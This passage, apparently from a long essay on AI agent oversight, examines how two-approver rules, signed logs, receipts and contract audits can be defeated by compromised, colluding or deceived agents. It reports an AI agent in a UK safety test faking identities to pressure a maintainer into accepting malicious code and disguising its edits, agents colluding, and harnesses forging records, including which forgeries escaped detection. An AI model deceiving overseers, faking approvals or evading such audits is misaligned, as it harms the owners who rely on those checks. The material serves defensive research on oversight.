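An adversary that controls only agent A can still steer agent B if B learns about the payment mainly from A. Agent A can do this without lying, by mentioning the overdue invoice and the supplier's complaint but leaving out that the bank details changed yesterday.

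In Project Vend, Claudius dealt with the customers and then asked Cash, the chief executive agent, to approve lenient treatment for them. To the extent that Cash relied on Claudius's account, a customer who won over Claudius also influenced Cash. That could help explain Cash's high approval rate, although running both agents on the same model would have a similar effect, and Anthropic did not try to separate the two explanations.

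AgentCity has the reverse problem, because an approver helps to shape the proposal. Before agents debate a plan, the Regulatory Agent publishes data on past performance. Ruan and Zhang added this step because of research suggesting that debate between language models does not, on average, improve their answers unless something else favours the truth. If that is right, the agent supplying the evidence may influence the plan more than the agents debating it. An adversary that captured only the Regulatory Agent could steer the plan with selective data and then sign it, and the Legislative Agent might also sign in good faith.

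As a partial safeguard, AgentCity requires the signers to use registered programs for certain calculations. For instance, the Regulatory Agent cannot make up a fairness score, because it has to compute the score with a program whose hash is on the blockchain. Auditors can inspect the program, but even a correct program gives a misleading score if the agent feeds it cherry-picked data.

The proposer may also control how the approver is consulted. Jing notes that Microsoft's guidance for companies cites financial services in which one agent prepares transactions and another validates them. This arrangement fails if the first agent can route its own approval through the second, as in the industry warning mentioned earlier. Suppose agent A can call agent B as a tool and write B's instructions. A could ask B whether the order is correctly formatted, then present B's "yes", with its genuine signature,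 as approval to pay.

To prevent this, the software that carries out the action should send the original order directly to B, with instructions that A cannot edit, and receive B's answer directly. He and Yu's design does most of this. The control system sends the proposal to the validators, and each signs a vote that includes hashes of the proposal and the evidence, so the proposer cannot turn a refusal into an approval or attach an old vote to a new proposal. But the proposer still compiles much of the evidence, and the hashes only identify the evidence a vote refers to. They cannot show whether the proposer left anything out.

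### One agent posing as several people

An adversary can sometimes invent a second party instead of capturing one. Anthropic's staff did this to Claudius as a prank. During a vote on a name for the new chief executive, an employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague then told Claudius that their entire part of the organisation had voted for it, and Claudius believed this without evidence. After the colleague proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive. The invented votes briefly put Mihir in the approving role, until the project's overseers stepped in and gave the job back to Cash.

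AI agents have also tried this on people. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes unsanctioned behaviour during a routine test of advanced models' hacking abilities. AISI had deliberately made the conditions permissive, giving the models access to the open internet and switching off some safety filters. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* attributes most of the behaviour to an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5, and a couple of actions to one running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

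In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. AISI's statement, quoted by Pinsent Masons, says the agent created fake online identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* adds that when someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also used fake accounts to simulate independent approval. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused it. AISI said it knew of no real-world harm.

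The incident shows that an agent may try to fake independent support without anyone telling it to. It does not show that the tactic defeats a well-designed approval rule, because the fake accounts could praise the code but only the maintainer could accept it. If the project had accepted any code that two accounts approved, the agent could have supplied both accounts.

One countermeasure is to make identities expensive. Ruan and Zhang calculate that flooding AgentCity with 50 fake agents would tie up 50,000 units in registration deposits. But an agent gets its deposit back if it leaves voluntarily with no job in progress, so an undetected attacker loses only the use of the money for a while. A deposit also does much less to discourage an attacker who needs two identities than one who needs 50.

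As with other Sybil attacks, counting only approvals from identities that the organisation registered in advance is more effective. This defence depends on whoever keeps the register, who must not repeat Claudius's mistake of adding a new approver based on an unverified claim.

### Agents that coordinate on their own

Agents may also begin to work together without an outside adversary. This is closer to collusion than to single-adversary control, but it can defeat a two-signature rule just as thoroughly. The usual countermeasure is to keep approvers from communicating. He and Yu run each validator in a container without ordinary network access and destroy the container after the vote, so validators can't directly confer or build a relationship over several decisions. The company still has to make sure the isolation works, and even perfect isolation can't stop two copies of one model from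 independently reaching the same bad conclusion.

### Weak checking without an adversary

Two approvers can also let a bad order through because each relies on the other. People tend to take less care when others share a duty, which psychologists call "diffusion of responsibility", and teams of AI agents may behave similarly.

On the payments desk, agent A might not confirm the supplier's new account number, on the assumption that B will check the order. B might then sign on the assumption that A has confirmed the number. The bank would receive the same two valid signatures as from an adversary controlling both agents. Separating the keys would not prevent this, because nobody has captured either key.

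Relying on each other can even make two approvers worse than one. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent working alone misses 5% of bad orders, but that each of two agents misses 25% because it expects the other to catch them. If their misses are independent, both will miss

$$0.25^2 = 6.25\%$$

of bad orders. More generally, if one agent alone misses a share $p$, adding a second does harm once each agent's miss rate rises above $\sqrt{p}$, which is about 22% in this example. Any correlation between their misses would lower that threshold.

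One possible remedy is to require each agent to carry out specific checks itself. In Project Vend, adding a chief executive did little to improve the performance of Claudius, the AI agent running the shop, but making Claudius follow a procedure was among the most effective changes. It had to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a customer, and its quotes became more realistic.

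A company could apply this to the payments desk by telling B to confirm the account number from a separate source for every order and record the result, so that B could no longer leave that check to A.

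## Valid procedure and correct outcome

If the company tells agent B to phone every supplier, confirm its account number and record the result, B will log a confirmation for each payment. But an adversary who controls B can log the same confirmation without phoning anyone. The company therefore can't tell from a complete log whether the agents followed the procedure or whether it should have made the payment.

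An authorisation is procedurally valid if the required identities took the required steps in the right order. It is substantively correct if the action is the one they should have authorised, given the facts and the owner's aims. The payment of 48,000 euros can have either property without the other.

| | The supplier receives the money | A criminal receives the money |
|---|---|---|
| Valid procedure | A and B check the order and both sign it | One adversary controls A and B, and has both sign |
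| Invalid procedure | B is offline on the due date, so a bank employee releases the payment on A's signature alone | A thief exploits a fault in the bank's software that lets through an order with one signature |

When the bank employee waives the second signature on a genuine invoice, the company loses nothing, but it still has reason to complain because the employee might do the same for a forged one. The missing signature at least leaves a trace, whereas an adversary with both keys leaves a compliant record, meaning a log that passes every procedural check whether or not the action was right. AgentCity concedes this case in NP-6.

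How far a compliant record should reassure the company depends on how often harmful orders produce one. Suppose, for illustration, that one order in a thousand is harmful, that every correct order leaves a compliant record, and that a share $q$ of the harmful ones do too. The chance that an order with a compliant record is harmful is then

$$\frac{0.001q}{0.001q + 0.999}.$$

If B is independent and refuses 99% of harmful orders, $q$ is 0.01 and the chance is about one in 100,000. If one adversary controls both agents, $q$ is 1 and the chance is still one in a thousand, so the company learns nothing from the record, which looks the same in both cases.

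### Clark and Wilson: separation in place of inspection

The Clark-Wilson model was an early attempt to connect computer records to the facts they describe. MIT computer scientist David Clark and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney published it in 1987. They argued that military computer security focused on secrecy, while businesses worried more about fraud and error. *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (Katzke and Ruthberg, 1989) reprinted the paper with Clark and Wilson's later comments.

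In the model, users can change important data only through approved programs that keep the data consistent. For example, a bookkeeping program that takes 48,000 euros out of the cash account must also reduce the company's debts by the same amount. If the books balance at the start and every program preserves the balance, they will balance after any number of transactions, even if they record goods that never arrived.

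A computer cannot check whether goods are in the storeroom, so Clark and Wilson relied on separation of duty. One employee orders the goods, another records the delivery and a third authorises payment. Anyone who invents a purchase then needs a colleague to record a delivery that never happened. Separation of duty thus checks the facts indirectly, because several people see different parts of what happened and a false record needs all of them to go along with it. This fails if one adversary controls all the roles, or if everyone relies on the same forged email.

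Clark and Wilson also wanted an occasional check outside normal transactions. In later comments they wrote that this check must compare the data with external reality, for instance by counting stock, and acknowledged that their paper had not discussed this. They also recognised that a computer alone cannot establish whether two registered users are the same person. The only remedy they could offer was more separation of duty, with two people required to register each user.

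A working group at the same workshop considered how much of the world a check should cover. A check that covers only a typist can show whether the typist copied a form correctly, but not whether the form was true. Similarly, agent B can catch A's copying errors by comparing the order with the invoice, but has to look elsewhere to learn whether the invoice is genuine. The group also thought that two people who reach a result by different methods provide stronger separation than two who repeat the same task, but it left this idea for further research and did not test it.

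Some decisions cannot be checked against an external fact when they are made. Clark and Wilson gave the example of weather forecasts, which nobody can compare with reality until the day arrives. AgentCity's signers often have the same problem because they approve a plan before anyone has done the work.

### Testing the controls and testing the payments

Auditors have long separated these two kinds of evidence. In a test of controls, an auditor might pick fifty payments and check that two people approved each one before the money moved. In a substantive test, the auditor checks the payments themselves, for instance whether the supplier exists and what the company owed it. Auditors who find good controls can do less substantive testing, but ISA 330, the international standard on how auditors respond to risk, requires some for every material class of transactions.

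Fifty orders on the payments desk, each with two valid signatures, would pass a test of controls even if an adversary held both keys. Checking each order against its invoice is a substantive test, but it helps only if the adversary did not also write the invoice.

Rita Crundwell, the comptroller of Dixon, Illinois, is an example of a thief who supplied the evidence. She stole $53.7 million from the city of about 16,000 people over two decades, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Dixon Comptroller Rita Crundwell Sentenced To Nearly 20 Years*. In December 1990 she opened a bank account in the city's name that she alone controlled. She moved public money into it and spent the money on her horse-breeding business, among other things.

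Crundwell created 159 fictitious invoices from the State of Illinois to satisfy the city's auditors. On 8 September 2009, for example, she wrote a city cheque for $350,000 to "Treasurer" and deposited it in the secret account. A matching invoice described a sewer project that the state had supposedly completed. Later that day she used $225,000 of the money to cover a cheque for a horse. An auditor who compared the city's cheque with the invoice would have found that they agreed, because Crundwell had produced both.

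The bank's statements contradicted Crundwell's claims all along, but she collected the city's mail herself, and when she was away she had a relative or colleagues set aside the statements for the secret account. In 2011 she took twelve weeks of unpaid leave, and the employee standing in for her requested all of the city's bank statements. These included statements for an account unknown to the mayor, who reported Crundwell to the authorities.

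The Day's *Town hall worker in Illinois accused of stealing $30 million*, an early news report, described investigators trying to work out how Rita Crundwell had hidden the scheme from outside auditors for at least six years. It had in fact lasted more than twenty. Crundwell had handled all of the city's finances since 1983, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Dixon Comptroller Rita Crundwell Pleads Guilty to Federal Fraud Charge* (2012), so the case is evidence about records rather than about two approvers. It shows that a record's route to the auditor matters as well as its author. The bank issued accurate statements for two decades, but they gave no protection while Crundwell controlled the mail. For this reason ISA 505, the auditing standard on outside confirmations, requires auditors to keep control of the requests they send. If an auditor had written directly to the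 State of Illinois about the sewer project, the reply would probably have exposed the invoice as false.

### Rawls and the criminal trial

The philosopher John Rawls drew a more general version of the distinction in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). In what he called imperfect procedural justice, the right outcome is defined independently of the procedure, but no practical procedure is sure to produce it. His example is a criminal trial. The right outcome is to convict the defendant if and only if they committed the crime, but a court that follows every rule can still convict an innocent person.

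Payment approval is imperfect in the same way. How much the company owes a supplier does not depend on what A and B sign. The two-signature rule may be a good way to get the payment right, but following it does not make the payment correct.

Rawls contrasted this with pure procedural justice, where there is no separate standard for judging the result and a fair procedure makes any result fair. If several people freely place a series of fair bets, the final distribution of their money is fair because the bets were. Some decisions in agent systems come close to this. If two producers in AgentCity made equally good bids for a task, the Regulatory Agent could choose between them by a fair lottery, and neither outcome would be a mistake. The vote to name the chief executive of Anthropic's shop was similar, since any name the staff really chose would have been right.

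But as Rawls pointed out, a pure procedure makes an outcome fair only if people actually carry it out. The invented votes for "Big Dawg" spoiled the naming vote even though nobody could say which name was correct. An adversary who controls the lottery program can likewise pick the winner and then record a proper draw, so even here a compliant record is not enough to show that the outcome was fair.

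In 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain, and withdrew about 3.6 million ether. The contract had run as written, but most of the Ethereum community adopted a change that returned the money, while a minority kept the original ledger. Most users evidently judged the outcome by a standard other than the code. This conflicts with the argument, sometimes made by supporters of smart contracts, that "code is law", meaning that whatever a contract does is correct because all parties accepted its code. If that were so, every authorisation on a blockchain would be a case of pure procedure.

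When agents act for an owner, a valid procedure is rarely enough to make the outcome correct. An owner's decision to give 48,000 euros to charity may be enough to make the gift correct, but an agent that approves the gift can still be wrong, because the owner may have wanted something else.

### What a signed log can establish

In many logs of AI agents, the agent or the software that runs it signs the entries, and each entry includes a hash of the one before it, forming a hash chain. Changing an old entry changes its hash, which then no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. Whoever holds the signing key could rebuild the whole chain, but an outside party that had kept a copy of an earlier hash as a checkpoint could detect this.

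If B writes in its log that the supplier confirmed the new account number, the signature shows that B's key signed the statement, but not that anyone spoke to the supplier. The signatures and hashes also do not reveal when B leaves out an entry, because there is nothing to verify.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves the point about missing entries, using the example of a firm that states "a person approves every external email". An auditor can test this claim only after someone has specified the exact policy, the emails and dates it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes each record, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The possible verdicts are that the records support the claim, contradict it, or leave it undecidable.

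In a constructed teaching case, the agent's log for March passes every signature and hash check and lists three external emails with attachments. The firm's mail gateway, which handles all outgoing mail, recorded four from the agent's account. The server that stores people's approvals has no approval for the fourth. Zhao still calls the fourth email undecidable, because a person may have sent it from the same account. To determine whether the agent sent it, the gateway would have to record which program sent each email.

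Zhao's Corollary 3 applies whenever the agent could have broken the policy without changing any independent record. Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints on the agent's own entries then cannot justify a verdict that the records support the claim. The proof compares two possible histories:

1. In one history, a person approved every email the agent sent in March.
2. In the other, the agent sent one more email without approval and left it out of the log.
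3. The log entries are the same in both histories, so every signature, hash and checkpoint verifies in both.
4. A rule that reads only those records must give the same verdict for both histories.
5. The claim is false in the second history, so a rule that never errs cannot declare it supported in either.

The proof assumes that the agent may leave actions out of the log but never invents them, so a signed log can mislead even when every entry is true. Contradicting a claim takes less evidence than confirming it. One email that the agent certainly sent and a complete list of approvals that omits it are enough. Zhao has not tested the method on real logs.

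Even a fully supported claim would show only that the firm followed its procedure. Zhao states that an approval does not show what the approver understood, and the person may have approved an email that should never have been sent.

### When the key's owner did not sign

Investigators also use logs to decide who was responsible. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) proposes a system in which robots and AI agents sign every message they send and cite the earlier messages they are acting on. If someone deletes a cited message, the remaining citations show that it is missing. The system then estimates which agents caused a harmful outcome, and counts an agent as culpable only if its own signed messages broke a duty registered in advance.

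The guarantees depend on three assumptions, including that nobody steals a signing key, which means the owner of a key took every action signed with it. They still hold if key-holders are malicious. When an insider signs something harmful and the record attributes it to that insider, Du and Chen regard that as the desired result.

This works when a dishonest agent uses its own key, but not when a thief has copied the keys of A and B. Audita would accept the harmful order as the work of both agents, and could no longer guarantee that it never blames an agent that did its duty. In Du and Chen's tests, forged entries failed verification and left the verdict unchanged. Those tests did not cover stolen keys, which produce entries that pass verification.

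Du and Chen also prove a limit that applies even when the keys are safe. They call a standard of conduct sound if it clears every agent that did its duty, and complete if it catches every wrong output that caused the harm. Suppose B carries out every check in its instructions and still approves a bad order. A sound standard must clear B, but a complete one must catch the error. Where honest errors are possible, no standard based only on an agent's recorded inputs, messages and duties can be both sound and complete. To achieve both, the auditor would have to work out the correct decision independently.

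### A second writer

Researchers have measured how much an outside record helps. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied the records left by harnesses, the programs that run an AI model, carry out its requests to use tools, and usually write the log. It examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. A language model made these judgements from the source code, and a model from another company also found none.

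In one test, Dai and colleagues gave a harness a hash chain and had it write false records. The harness left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

Ordinary software also lost information without any interference. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool request per reply. When a model sent several, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection, leaving a record that looked complete. It rejected replies for this or one other reason in 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5.

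Dai and colleagues then asked whether a careful reader could tell something was wrong. They made one change to each of 115 records and gave the originals and altered copies to three AI models and a panel of people, who saw one record at a time. The "outside ledger" in the table is a separate log, which they tested on other sets of records.

| Who checked the records | Altered records detected | Unaltered records flagged in error |
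|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Human panel, by majority | 37% | 10% |
| Outside ledger, rules fixed in advance | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

Gemini detected the most alterations, but it also flagged about two in five of the unaltered records. The models were much better at identifying the software fault that the agent had worked on, which they did in 74% to 91% of runs. So a reader can understand a record well enough to explain what happened and still fail to notice that part of it is false. The models also overestimated by 18 to 55 percentage points the share of their evidence that came from sources other than the agent's own words.

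A separate process outside the harness wrote the ledger, logging every message to and from the model, every program that started and every file that changed. A fixed set of rules compared the ledger with the harness's record, treating anything found only in the ledger as an omission and anything found only in the record as an invention or a change.

The figures of 64 out of 66 and no false alarms come from the cleanest test, in which Dai and colleagues committed to the rules before the runs. In an earlier test on unfamiliar records, the comparison detected 109 of 115 alterations. The false alarms in that test are harder to judge, because the rules flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records with only the exceptions the researchers had named beforehand, and one after they added more exceptions.

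In another test, an AI model studied the rules and tried to add false statements that would escape detection. New sentences failed in all 65 attempts, but copying a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record worked all 35 times. A small repair then stopped all 50 attempts in a second round, but it also raised two false alarms among 21 unaltered records from one harness.

This is strong evidence that comparing two accounts finds false records better than reading one account closely. The evidence comes from short programming tasks and depends on the harness having no access to the ledger. It also depends on an honest operator, since whoever runs the system could rewrite both accounts. The model provider's stored copies offer some protection against such rewriting. Dai and colleagues retrieved copies of 708 calls to the model, and all matched the ledger exactly.

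On the payments desk, a ledger of this kind could expose B's false log entry about phoning the supplier, because the ledger would contain no phone call. But if the adversary had B phone a number from the forged notice, and an accomplice confirmed the criminal's bank account, the ledger and the log would agree. Both would be accurate, even though the payment was a theft.

### Receipts from the service that acts

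The bank that carries out a payment is well placed to write a second record of it, since it must receive the order. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that services sign receipts for what agents ask them to do. The service encrypts each receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then publishes it in a public log that outside witnesses help protect from tampering. The agent and its operator hold neither the service's signing key nor the owner's decryption key, so they cannot forge a receipt or read one.

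Each receipt contains hashes of the request and the response, the type of action, the time, and whether the service accepted the request. If an adversary sent the bank an order with the criminal's account number and later showed the company a version with the supplier's number, the hash would not match. If the adversary showed the company the real order, the receipt would match, because the bank would have confirmed only what A and B asked for, not whether they should have asked for it.

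A receipt also proves nothing about actions that bypass participating services. Figuera acknowledges that an owner who finds no receipts cannot tell whether the agent did nothing or acted elsewhere, and that a service working with the operator can sign a false receipt. The public log may return only ten receipts when it holds twenty. Those ten would pass every cryptographic check, much as the bank statements that reached Dixon's other employees were genuine. An owner can reduce this risk by searching several independent logs or downloading an entire log.

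Receipts take little computing time to produce, with a median of about half a millisecond each in Figuera's tests on a laptop. The greater obstacle is that services have little reason to issue them. Figuera wrote in May 2026 that no service had adopted the scheme.

The supplier's own account, which A and B cannot alter, is the best outside record of whether the 48,000 euros arrived. The supplier will notice that the money is missing and ask for it, even if every log at the company is in order, but only after it has left the company.

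## What automated checks catch and what they miss

The supplier complains only after the 48,000 euros have gone. A program could check every order, rather than a sample, before the bank pays, and could stop a bad one in time. But it can only compare an order with the information it has, and an adversary who controls both approvers may have supplied that information.

### AgentCity's Codification Audit

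In AgentCity, the Codification Agent turns the agreed specification into bytecode, the low-level instructions that a blockchain runs. Few people can read bytecode, so a dishonest Codification Agent could hide a lot in it. AgentCity therefore requires it to use a registered compiler whose hash is on the blockchain. The resulting contract must also pass a Codification Audit before the Legislative and Regulatory Agents give their final approval. The audit has three steps:

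1. A structural scan searches the bytecode for forbidden instructions. It also checks that the contract has all the functions it needs, and that any function able to change the contract's records restricts who can use it.
2. A second program compares the contract with the specification. The two must have the same tasks, connected in the same way, and some of their settings must match.
3. Human adjudicators review the contract. This step is mandatory only for high-risk jobs.

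Ruan and Zhang sort the ways of corrupting a contract into eight classes, M1 to M8. They conclude that the two automated steps eliminate M1 to M4 but miss M5 to M8. They estimate that human reviewers would often miss M5 to M8 too. The table gives an example of each class, using the job of classifying web pages.

| Class | Illustration | Automated steps |
|---|---|---|
| M1: forbidden instruction | The contract contains an instruction that lets another program's code rewrite its records | Catch it |
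| M2: missing access control | Anyone can mark the classifying task as finished | Catch it |
| M3: changed wiring | The specification has three tasks and the contract has four | Catch it |
| M4: missing function | The contract has no function for cancelling the job | Catch it |
| M5: hidden logic | The contract skips its usual checks if a page's title contains the word "pineapple" | Miss it |
| M6: skewed setting | The penalty for swapping software is 5 units instead of 500 | Mostly miss it |
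| M7: runaway loop | The contract goes through a list of pages one by one, and someone submits a list too long for it to finish | Miss it |
| M8: badly ordered payment | The contract pays a producer before recording the payment, so the producer can claim again in between | Miss it |

M7 works because every step a contract takes uses gas, a fee for computation, and each block of the blockchain has a gas limit.

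M8, usually called reentrancy, is easy to write by accident. A reviewer found an example in AgentCity's outline code, in the function that returns a departing agent's deposit. Ruan and Zhang corrected it and report that they found no others. But their outline of another function, which returns a producer's deposit after a task, still sends the money before deleting the record of the deposit. If programmers followed it literally, a producer could write a contract that claimed the same deposit repeatedly. The automated steps would not catch this, because neither analyses the order of calls.

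Even for M1 to M4, "eliminate" describes the design, not a test result. The scan covers only the contract's own bytecode, so it would miss a forbidden instruction in another contract that this one calls, unless the audit scans that contract too.

### When the adversary writes the specification

The audit mainly defends against a dishonest Codification Agent, but in NP-6 the adversary controls the Legislative and Regulatory Agents. Ruan and Zhang argue that the audit would limit even this adversary to M5 to M8. Their conclusion does not follow, because the adversary wrote a specification that some of the checks depend on.

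If the designers fix the list of forbidden instructions in advance, colluding signers cannot get around the search for them by writing a different plan. The same is true of the check for required functions and most of the check on access control, although the access control scan confirms only that a function restricts who can use it, not that it admits the right users.

The check for M3 compares the contract's tasks and connections with those in the specification. Suppose the adversary adds a task to the web-page job that deletes criticism of a certain company from each page before the classifiers see it. If a dishonest Codification Agent adds it only to the contract, the comparison will find three tasks in the specification and four in the contract. But if the colluding signers put the task in the specification, an honest Codification Agent will copy it into the contract, and the check will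 miss it because both have the same four tasks.

Only one of the three harms that NP-6 names, false penalties, falls within M5 to M8, as a case of M6. Harmful wiring that matches the specification is not M3 and fits no later class. Malicious task assignments have no class, and software that the adversary has properly registered will match its registered hash.

Ruan and Zhang also attribute attacks to the colluding signers that would be hard for them to carry out. M5, M7 and M8 are faults in the contract's code, which the signers do not write. In AgentCity's main text, the Codification Agent fills in a template and may not change the template's logic. To get such a fault into a contract, the signers would need a corrupt Codification Agent, a corrupt compiler or a faulty template. They can put a harmful task in the specification without any of these.

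The main text also describes a check that would be harder to corrupt, which compares each setting in the finished contract with the proposal the producers voted for. The two signers do not write that proposal by themselves. But producers submit proposals in ordinary language, so someone has to turn a proposal into exact settings before a program can make the comparison. The vote also comes before the bidding, so it does not cover who will do the work.

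### What fixed limits still prevent

In AgentCity, humans set limits that no specification may exceed, even if its signers collude. A job may not go over the budget cap, its software must match a registered hash, and each producer must put up a minimum deposit. Ruan and Zhang say that unconstitutional legislation is therefore "impossible, not merely punishable". The budget cap in particular limits how much colluding signers can steal.

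To see how much the limits achieve, let $F$ be the set of contracts that pass the absolute checks, and $C(r)$ the set of contracts that match a specification $r$. If honest agents wrote $r$, the audit admits only $F \cap C(r)$. An adversary who can choose any specification within the permitted set $L$ can deploy anything in

$$\bigcup_{r \in L} \bigl(F \cap C(r)\bigr).$$

The comparison with the specification no longer rules out any particular plan, so the protection depends on $F$ and on how narrow $L$ is.

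Many of AgentCity's limits are loose. Its anomaly detector freezes software that strays too far from its normal behaviour. The example specification sets the trigger at 2 standard deviations, which would flag about 2.3% of ordinary behaviour if that behaviour were normally distributed. The rules permit any value from 1 to 5. At 5, the detector would flag about one ordinary action in 3.5 million and miss all but the most extreme misconduct. When several services perform a task separately, the rules require at least half of them, rounded up, to agree. The outline code labels this a majority, but half of two services is one, so two services need not agree.

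The automated checks don't limit some harmful choices. The validation procedure has no rule about penalties, so a penalty of 5 units passes. The specification also sets how the system will verify each task, and any of three methods is acceptable, so colluding signers can pick an automatic check for a task that should have human review. They can also choose which filters the finished output must pass. Humans must have approved every filter on the list, but an empty list also satisfies that rule, and the outline code releases any output that has no filters to pass. The designers may intend humans to set a minimum list.

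A limit is also weak if it relies on a value the adversary supplied. For example, the minimum deposit depends on a task's risk level, which the specification states. If the audit also takes the risk level from the specification, colluding signers could label a dangerous task as low-risk and avoid the mandatory human review.

The designers could fix most of these problems by letting only humans set penalties, risk levels and output filters. Fixed limits would still stop only the kinds of harm that someone had foreseen, so a budget cap would not stop a task that deletes criticism but spends less than the cap.

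### Form, reference and world

The same distinction applies to automated checks outside AgentCity. A check of form applies fixed rules to the action itself, such as a ban on certain instructions or a test that an account number has the right length. A check against a reference compares the action with a document, such as a specification or a policy. A check against the world compares the action with facts that do not depend on such documents, such as who owns the account.

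An adversary who controls both approvers can pass a check of form by filling in the order correctly. To pass a check against a reference, the adversary must be able to write or replace the reference. To pass a check against the world, the adversary must control the source of the facts or the channel that delivers them.

### A reference that the agents cannot change

Checks against a reference can work very well if the reference is out of the agents' reach. Chepuri and Srivastava's robots, for instance, had to follow a mission that a human operator had signed. *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) applies the idea to agents that send emails and make payments. The user signs a manifest, a precise list of what the agent may do.

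In one AID-Guard example, the user approves a single reimbursement email to a particular recipient. A compromised agent might replace the recipient just before sending. AID-Guard compares the final request with the manifest at the moment of sending and blocks the altered version. If the email provider's reply gets lost, AID-Guard keeps the approval reserved until it can confirm whether the email went out, so that one approval cannot produce two emails.

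When the adversary fully controlled the agent that proposed actions, AID-Guard blocked all 44 attacks and allowed all 44 matching legitimate requests. This is good evidence, but with so few attempts, the result is also compatible with a true attack success rate of about 7%. However, requiring an exact match with the manifest reduced agents' success on harmless tasks by 35 to 44 percentage points, presumably because users cannot foresee every detail of a task. Agents completed more of these tasks with a looser version, and the researchers saw no unsafe actions in 864 runs comparing the two versions.

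Tong and colleagues assume that the user's key, the screen on which the user reviews the manifest and the program that holds the account passwords are intact. They exclude from their scope any route to an action that the system's maintainer forgot to list, and whether the manifest was a good idea. AgentCity could get similar protection by having the person who commissions a job sign the list of tasks.

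L6, the policy engine in AAM/5C, also has a reference that the agents cannot change, because two humans must sign any policy that widens the agents' powers. But a policy may depend on facts, such as whether a security scanner has found a flaw in a payment program that the agents want to isolate. L6 does not examine the program itself, so it relies on the scanner's report. Goujon therefore requires attested inputs, which come with evidence of which component supplied them, and assumes that those components are intact.

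Attestation should stop a compromised agent from inventing a scanner report. It does not help if the scanner is wrong, or if an uncompromised mail server accurately passes on a forged email about a supplier's bank details. L6 always gives the same answer to the same input, so anyone who can get a false input attested can get the permission every time.

### Comparing the log with what changed

Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, proposes a check that looks at the world directly. A program takes a snapshot of the files or other objects that the agents can change, lets the agents work, and then takes another snapshot. Let $D$ be the changes between the snapshots, and $S$ the changes that the log records as approved and carried out. Each entry names an operation and its target, such as deleting a particular file. The run passes only if

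$$D = S,$$

counting repeats. This catches an action that nobody approved, a log entry for something that never happened, an approved action that silently failed, and an action that hit the wrong target.

In 27,000 runs on folders of invented company documents, the check passed all 5,400 clean runs and flagged all 21,600 in which Metere had introduced one of these four faults. We would expect a perfect score, since each fault is by definition a mismatch between $D$ and $S$. The result is good evidence that the program works as intended, but little evidence of how often real attacks would take one of these forms.

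In a second experiment, language models from ten families wrote 4,816 attack messages. A system that combined the comparison with a scanner for leaked data blocked 76.3% of them and raised no false alarms on 4,908 harmless messages. Metere attributes the misses to attacking models that refused or failed to produce a real attack.

Metere acknowledges that the check ignores content. An agent with approval to add one line to a file could add a different line and still pass. On the payments desk, a transfer of 480,000 euros to the right supplier would match an approval for 48,000, because the operation and the account are the same. Comparing the amounts would catch that error, but the payment to the criminal would still pass, because A and B approved a payment to that account and the bank made it.

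The comparison therefore tests whether approved actions happened, not whether anyone should have approved them. It works only if the adversary cannot access the log's storage, the signing key or the software that runs the agents, which Metere assumes.

### Repeated compilation and formal verification

Ruan and Zhang propose two further remedies for a dishonest Codification Agent and leave both to future work. One is repeated compilation, in which two out of three Codification Agents must produce identical bytecode. If one agent added the "pineapple" rule and the other two were honest, its bytecode would not match theirs.

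Identical bytecode is a demanding standard, however, because different compilers, or different settings of one compiler, usually produce different bytecode from the same source code. Honest agents would therefore have to use the same compiler in the same way, which AgentCity's rule about a registered compiler already encourages. A corrupt compiler could then put the same flaw in all three versions. Ken Thompson showed in 1984 how a compiler can insert a back door that appears nowhere in a program's source code. A compromised model provider could have a similar effect if all three agents used its model. Because two matching versions are enough for approval, no two of the three translations should share a trust domain, including their compilers and models. That is hard to achieve while also requiring identical bytecode, which usually depends on a shared compiler.

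Formal verification proves mathematically that a smart contract meets its specification for every possible input. Firms have used it on real contracts for years, and AI agents can now do much of the work. In *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (2026), software translates the contract's source code into a draft specification. An agent then completes the draft, tests it against the bytecode, and compares the two block by block before the proofs begin.

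These comparisons revealed errors in the specifications themselves, mostly about the order of events. One draft assumed that a contract read a whole list of requests before acting on any of them, when it read and handled them one at a time. The work also uncovered odd behaviour in bytecode that is easy to overlook when reading the source code. For example, when a contract replaces a stored list, the code that clears the old data can stop immediately and leave that data in place if a memory address grows past $2^{256}$ and wraps around.

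Formal verification could rule out M5 and M8, and also M7 if the proof covers gas, as in *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* (2026). But it only checks that the contract matches a specification. If the specification comes from the contract's own source code, harmful source code will produce a harmful specification, and the proof will succeed. The proof will also succeed if colluding signers wrote the specification and the contract follows it.

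Proving a few properties that humans had written before the job began would be more useful against colluding signers. One might be that a contract never sends money to an account outside an approved list. The signers could not weaken it by writing a different plan, so long as they did not control the list. This approach suits payments and access rights, which are easy to define precisely. A formal property requiring a report to treat companies fairly would be much harder to write.

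### How well AI systems find flaws in contracts

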